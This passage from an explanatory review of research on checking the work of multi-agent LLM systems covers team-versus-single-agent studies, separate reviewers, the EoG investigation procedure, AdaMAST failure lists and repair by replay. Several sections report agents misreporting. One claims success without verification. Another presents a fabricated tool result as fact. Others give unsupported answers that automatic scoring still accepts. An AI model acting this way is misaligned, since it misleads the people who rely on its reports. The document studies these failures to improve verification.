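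The exception is the 100-token budget, where most of the teams are ahead. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because the models produce almost no useful reasoning with so few tokens. Gemini's budgets are also approximate. Several calls produce more visible reasoning than one call with the same total limit, which favours the teams.

Teams sometimes outscored the single agent at higher token budgets too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10,000 tokens, the team with roles scored 71.8% on one set of questions and 44.7% on the other, while the single agent scored 69.2% and 42.8%. But Tran and Kiela report that above 100 tokens the single agent was always the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

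They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of *C*. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A result called the data processing inequality then gives:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal agent that reads everything will do at least as well as one that reads only other agents' messages.

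Real models read imperfectly, so a team could sometimes do better than a single agent. To find out when, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Heavy masking, which replaces many tokens with a blank symbol, had a similar effect. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead at every amount tested. Dividing the work may therefore help when the text is badly corrupted, but the experiment did not include a dedicated checker.

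The inequality also assumes that the messages contain nothing beyond what the single agent could read. A verifier that runs a program or consults a new source adds information, so the argument does not apply to it.

Different approaches also fail on different questions, so a good checker could do better than either approach alone. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent and the sequential team were both right on 265. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the team on another 72. A judge that always chose the correct answer when either had produced it would score 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. However, the ensemble, which did have a judge, scored only 29.9% on these questions at the same total budget. Each of its members had fewer tokens to reason with, so the judge may have had worse answers to choose from.

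This study doesn't test the kind of verifier that the AG2 experiment used. Its skeptic works at the same time as the solvers and never sees a finished answer, and none of its checkers can send work back. The study's result still fits the debate study described earlier, in which assigning roles such as skeptic and verifier had no detectable effect.

### Teams that act in an environment

Tests that have models answer questions from memory may not show what teams do well. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025; not the group that measured correlated errors) tested agents that use tools and respond to the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and amount of computing. The 260 configurations covered six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game and software repair.

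Teams scored between 80.8% higher and 70.0% lower than a single agent, in relative terms. If the single agent scored 30%, for example, a team would score 54% at best and 9% at worst. The largest improvement was in financial analysis, where a central agent can divide the work into separate parts, and the largest decline was in planning, where each step depends on the previous ones. Every type of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent at planning.

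The study offers some support for separate checking. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked independently with nobody reviewing their results, and by a factor of 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator checking results before combining them.

A coordinator also assigns the work and decides what to pass on, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its checking. Errors also still grew, by a factor of 4.4. Magentic-One has a central coordinator too, yet it received many verification labels. This is compatible with the lower factor because Liu and colleagues compared Magentic-One with software teams that had dedicated checkers, not with agents working alone.

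Teams helped less when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because coordination then does more harm than good. Their statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in performance on data not used to fit it, although it picked the best type of team for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. The 45% figure is an average tendency, so developers can treat it as a reason to test a single agent first, but not as a fixed limit.

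### A new conversation or a different model

A developer who wants a separate checker has to decide what should be separate: the role, the conversation or the model. Song's experiment with 150 planted errors covers all three. This table adds more reviewers to the two combined scores given earlier:

| Reviewer | Sees the original request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the original conversation | Yes | 27.1% |
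| The same, reviewing a second time | Yes | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a subagent | Yes | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in a new conversation | No | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1% |

The subagent comes closest to a separate role on the same model, and it scored lower than the review in the original conversation. Song did not test that difference directly, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the role helped. Asking for another review in the original conversation scored lower still, and was the only condition significantly below the review in a new conversation.

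Changing the model affected which errors the reviewer found more than starting a new conversation did. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Claude's reviews in the original conversation and in a new one overlapped by 60%, about as much as repeated reviews under the same conditions, so a new conversation seems to make little difference to which errors the same model finds. Claude's reviews overlapped with those of the other models by 37–46%.

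Whether the different model is also better depends on the kind of work. On technical tutorials, all six conditions with a different model scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude in a new conversation scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. These differences are only suggestive because the experiment had ten items of each kind and no significance tests. The doubts about Claude's records in this experiment also apply here.

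A different model can also reject good work for new reasons. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. Song identified them by keyword search and did not validate the method, but the problem is plausible whenever a reviewer's training data are older than the software it reviews. If such a reviewer can block the work, a programmer may have to remove correct code.

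Lu and colleagues also found that the choice of checker may matter more as models improve. They compared base versions of Qwen models with versions trained further to reason through problems. This training raised accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. However, the trained models approved more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, though they became more useful as checkers of unrelated models.

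The benefit of checking also depended on the task and was largest for logic puzzles and mathematics. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check against the rules even if it was hard to solve. The gains were smaller for factual questions, because a checker needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. A second agent that relies only on the same model's memory therefore adds little on such questions.

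## Checks that rely on tests, tools and outside evidence

A test result, a server log or the user's original request can expose an error that agents relying on memory would all miss. In the debates described earlier, giving agents documents roughly halved the failure rate.

### Checking at several levels

Cemri and colleagues argue that a single easy check at the end of a run is not enough. They want agents to collect test output throughout the work, as programmers test code before adding it to a shared project, and to consult outside knowledge. They also want checks at two levels, low-level correctness and high-level objectives. For a chess program, it helps to split the lower level in two:

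| Question | Check | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program run? | Start it and enter a move | Error messages |
| Does each part follow the rules? | Try legal and illegal moves with every piece | The rules of chess, or positions with known answers |
| Does the whole program do what the user asked? | Play a full game in the way the user described | The original request |

For the second question, the expected results must come from somewhere other than the code. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can work out, without seeing the program, that White has exactly 20 legal moves in the starting position: 16 with pawns and four with knights. A program that lets bishops jump over other pieces would allow 30. But comparing move counts in this position can't reveal a mistake in castling, which is impossible on the first move.

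A program can follow every rule and still fail the third check. For example, the ChatDev game required coordinates even though the user had asked for moves such as "Ke8". Tests based on the code would have used coordinates too, so the error could be found only by comparing the game with the user's request.

A hypothetical calculation shows what each level might add. Suppose that a team writes 1,000 programs, 250 of them correct, and that the checks never reject a correct one. The first check lets through 90% of the faulty programs, the second lets through 40% of those that remain, and the third lets through half of the rest:

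| Stage | Faulty programs left | Share of remaining programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 750 | 25% |
| The program runs | 675 | 27% |
| Each part follows the rules | 270 | 48% |
| The whole meets the request | 135 | 65% |

The first check is cheap but barely improves the odds. Even after all three, about a third of the accepted programs are faulty.

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that no universal verifier exists. Code needs thorough tests, but even experts struggle to cover every unusual case. Question answering needs checks against trusted data, and reasoning benefits from symbolic validation, which applies formal rules to the steps. Some tasks need more than one of these. In the aquarium problem, a symbolic check would have confirmed the sum, but only comparing the solution with the question would have shown that the price of the fish was invented.

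The proposal itself has little direct support, since even its closest test, ChatDev's added review loop, was inconclusive.

### Moving the stopping decision into a program

In the incident investigations that Jha and colleagues studied, agents often accepted a diagnosis without examining the faulty component. In their alternative, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), the model no longer controls when the investigation ends. An ordinary program keeps a map of how components depend on each other and a list of components to examine, starting with those that raised alerts.

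For each component, the program fetches the logs, measurements and recent configuration changes. The model then labels the component as healthy, a symptom, an origin of the fault or undecided, and can suggest others to examine. If a label changes, the program puts the neighbouring components back on the list of components to examine. The investigation ends when the list is empty or the budget runs out.

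Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a flash sale that sends extra traffic through a chain of services until the database runs out of memory. Restarting the database, which looks like the cause, would help only until its memory filled again. When EoG returns to the database, the traffic figures show an unusual number of incoming requests. The model relabels the database as a symptom, and the program follows the traffic back to the sale.

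They compared EoG with the single agent described earlier, on the same 35 incidents:

| Model | Cause found in most of three runs, single agent | Cause found in most of three runs, EoG | Input tokens per run, single agent | Input tokens per run, EoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 89% | 0.78 million | 1.84 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | 89% | 0.23 million | 1.75 million |
| Kimi K2 | 29% | 89% | 1.02 million | 2.64 million |
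| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 94% | 5.38 million | 3.39 million |

These gains are large, but the advertised sevenfold improvement is an average of four ratios that range from 1.2 to 14. The ratios compare scores that also penalise naming wrong causes. The average score rose from 29% to 85%, or about threefold.

With three of the models, EoG read between 2.4 and 7.6 times as much text as the single agent, so some of the gain may come from reading more. That can't explain the gain for Gemini 3 Flash, which read 37% less with EoG. EoG's prompts also include advice, missing from the single agent's prompt, to suspect a traffic surge when a component runs out of resources without a local change. At least one of the benchmark's incidents is a traffic overload.

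To find out whether the separate program matters, Jha and colleagues gave the single agent EoG's procedure as written instructions. With these instructions, GPT-5.1 found the cause in most of its runs for only 3% of incidents, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 did so for none. This suggests that models can't reliably manage the procedure themselves, but Gemini's figures are odd. It found the cause at least once in 25 of the 35 incidents (71%). If the runs were independent, it should have done so at least twice in about nine incidents or more. A technical problem or a different way of counting may have affected the result.

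Another experiment removed the step that sends the program back to neighbouring components. The four models still found the cause in most of their runs for 74–86% of incidents, so most of the improvement came from searching systematically.

EoG mainly addresses early stopping and missing checks, because the model can't end an investigation while components remain on the list. It also returns to earlier conclusions, which makes contrary evidence harder to ignore. The model still assigns every label, so its verdicts can be wrong. A model also writes the final report, using another prompt that asks for what changed, when, and how that explains the symptoms.

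Jha and colleagues claim that EoG eliminates the failures in MAST's system design and verification categories. They do not report MAST labels for EoG's own runs, so the claim is a prediction based on EoG's design.

### Telling the checker what to look for

A reviewer told to "fix bugs" has to work out which bugs are likely. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri and colleagues present AdaMAST, which builds a list of likely failures from a system's own traces. Language models read a sample of traces and propose failure modes for the whole system, for particular roles and for the subject matter. The models then merge duplicates and remove unsupported entries.

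Four model annotators test the list on held-out traces. AdaMAST accepts the list if their average kappa for broad failure areas reaches 0.75 and the list covers enough failures. This tests only consistency, so Cemri and colleagues also compared model labels with those of human experts on *TRAIL*. The same annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 with AdaMAST's list and 0.52 with *TRAIL*'s own categories.

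The list can guide an agent while it works. At set points, the agent compares its recent steps with the list, and it must do so again before submitting. If it finds a problem, it has up to three attempts to repair it. After that, it must report what is still wrong instead of claiming success.

Cemri and colleagues tested this with two coding agents, Claude Code and SWE-agent, on a set of real software bugs:

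| Guidance | Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 (150 runs) | SWE-agent with GPT-5 (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% (96) | 50% (25) |
| Free-form reflection | Not tested | 60% (30) |
| MAST's 14 failure modes | 67.3% (101) | 68% (34) |
| AdaMAST's list | 70.7% (106) | 70% (35) |

With SWE-agent, AdaMAST beat the general MAST list by only one bug. Most of the benefit came from having the agent stop and check its work against any reasonable list. AdaMAST also built SWE-agent's list from runs on the same benchmark, so the list may contain hints about these bugs. Claude Code improved mainly at checking. It less often skipped verification or ignored syntax errors it had seen.

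The list can also help a verifier choose among finished attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 had five attempts at each task to choose from:

| Choice of attempt | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
| Verifier with MAST's list | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Verifier with AdaMAST's list | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
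| Perfect choice | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

The percentages are consistent with 87 to 89 tasks per column, so AdaMAST beat the general list by four tasks, three tasks and one task. The verifier also selected the most useful criteria with a separate procedure, so the list does not account for all of the gain over an average attempt.

In a third use, an optimiser uses a diagnosis of the agent system's failures to rewrite the system. On 655 held-out competition problems, systems produced this way scored 91.9% with AdaMAST's list, 89.5% with MAST's and 87.9% with free-form criticism. Each figure comes from one run of the optimiser, so chance could explain the differences. In one revision, the optimiser stopped using the verifier's verdict as a pass or fail and used it to raise a candidate answer's score.

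Building a list takes many model calls, but a developer can reuse it. Cemri and colleagues also found that a list of about 1,200 tokens was as useful as 114,000 tokens of raw traces for predicting whether Terminal-Bench runs would succeed. However, requiring a model to go through the list item by item before predicting lowered its accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. The model predicted failure too often, which suggests that a long checklist can make a verifier reject good work.

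AdaMAST is most useful against missing and shallow checks, and its compulsory review before submission also guards against stopping early. AdaMAST helps less with wrong verdicts. For example, an agent that misunderstands how bishops move will misapply an item about illegal moves unless it also runs a test or looks up the rule. The repair rule discourages agents from ignoring the problems they find, but the agent itself judges whether it has fixed them.

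### Diagnosing a failed run or running it again

A failed team sometimes succeeds when it is run again. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan and colleagues ask whether such a success means that the team corrected its mistake or just got lucky. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three agent-team frameworks, AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

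Luan and colleagues built a tool that records every model reply and tool result. It can replay a run up to a chosen step and then let the agents continue. The earlier events stay the same, so a different outcome can't come from a chance change before that step.

Their repair method combines fixed rules with a judge model that examines each step as the agents complete it. The method checks for four symptoms: a broken task requirement, repeated work without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between plan, action and result. In one Magentic-One run, for instance, an agent stated a distance as if a routing service had supplied it, although the service had returned nothing. If a step looks suspicious enough, the tool replays the run to that point and tells the agents what to correct.

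| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% (108) |
| Full rerun | Up to 3 | 6.9% (37) |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% (23) |
| Full rerun with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% (20) |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 3.7% (20) |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 1.3% (7) |

Diagnosing the failure worked better than running the team again, but only when the diagnosis identified a particular step. The critic agent did no better than an intervention at a random step. It reviewed only the failed output, so its poor result is weak evidence about critics that read the whole trace. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of finding the right step from the benefit of giving specific instructions.

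A single correction may take more computation than the table indicates, because the judge model has to examine the steps as the run proceeds. Still, three full reruns repaired far fewer failures than one correction did, so more reruns would be a poor substitute.

Successful runs were also unreliable. Luan and colleagues reran the tasks from 54 of them three times each. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the agents have overcome the original problem.

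Correcting suspicious steps mainly helps with missing checks and with evidence that agents have but don't act on. It can also catch a team repeating itself without making progress. It protects less against wrong verdicts by the judge model and against early stopping, which has no separate symptom in the method. Nearly 80% of the failures remained, and all the results come from one language model.

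### When the evidence is missing or incomplete

These methods depend on evidence that may be unavailable. An agent investigating an incident may find that nobody recorded the relevant measurements, and testing a repair on a live system may be too dangerous. Tools can also give different results at different times. In one case that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia's interface had returned a result for the original request but rejected the repeated one because there had been too many requests.

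Overlapping sources can make up for some missing data. When Jha and colleagues removed the traces that follow requests from service to service, EoG's results did not change significantly. The logs, measurements and event records often contained the same information. Overlap helps only if some record of the fault survives and the model identifies it as important.

Otherwise, the system should report its uncertainty. EoG lets the model label a component as undecided, and Jha and colleagues say that it signals uncertainty to the operator if it finds no origin. But its final prompt calls for "the most educated guess" in that situation, and the required output has no field for confidence, so an operator could easily mistake the guess for a finding.

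Cemri and colleagues suggest in their original MAST paper that agents should act only when their confidence is high enough, and otherwise gather more information. That requires a reliable measure of confidence, which the agents in the debates did not provide.

Tests that miss some faults can still be useful, but passing them does not prove that the work is correct. A careful report on the chess program would state which rules the tests covered.

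Scoring can discourage agents from admitting that they lack evidence. One task in Luan and colleagues' study was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages the agents extracted did not contain the weather records. After reflection or advice from a critic, the agents replied that they could not determine the rate. In a plain rerun, they answered 30% and admitted relying on general historical patterns. The benchmark's evaluator accepted that answer as correct. The 108 successful repairs were counted using the same kind of automatic scoring, so some of those may also be correct answers without supporting evidence.
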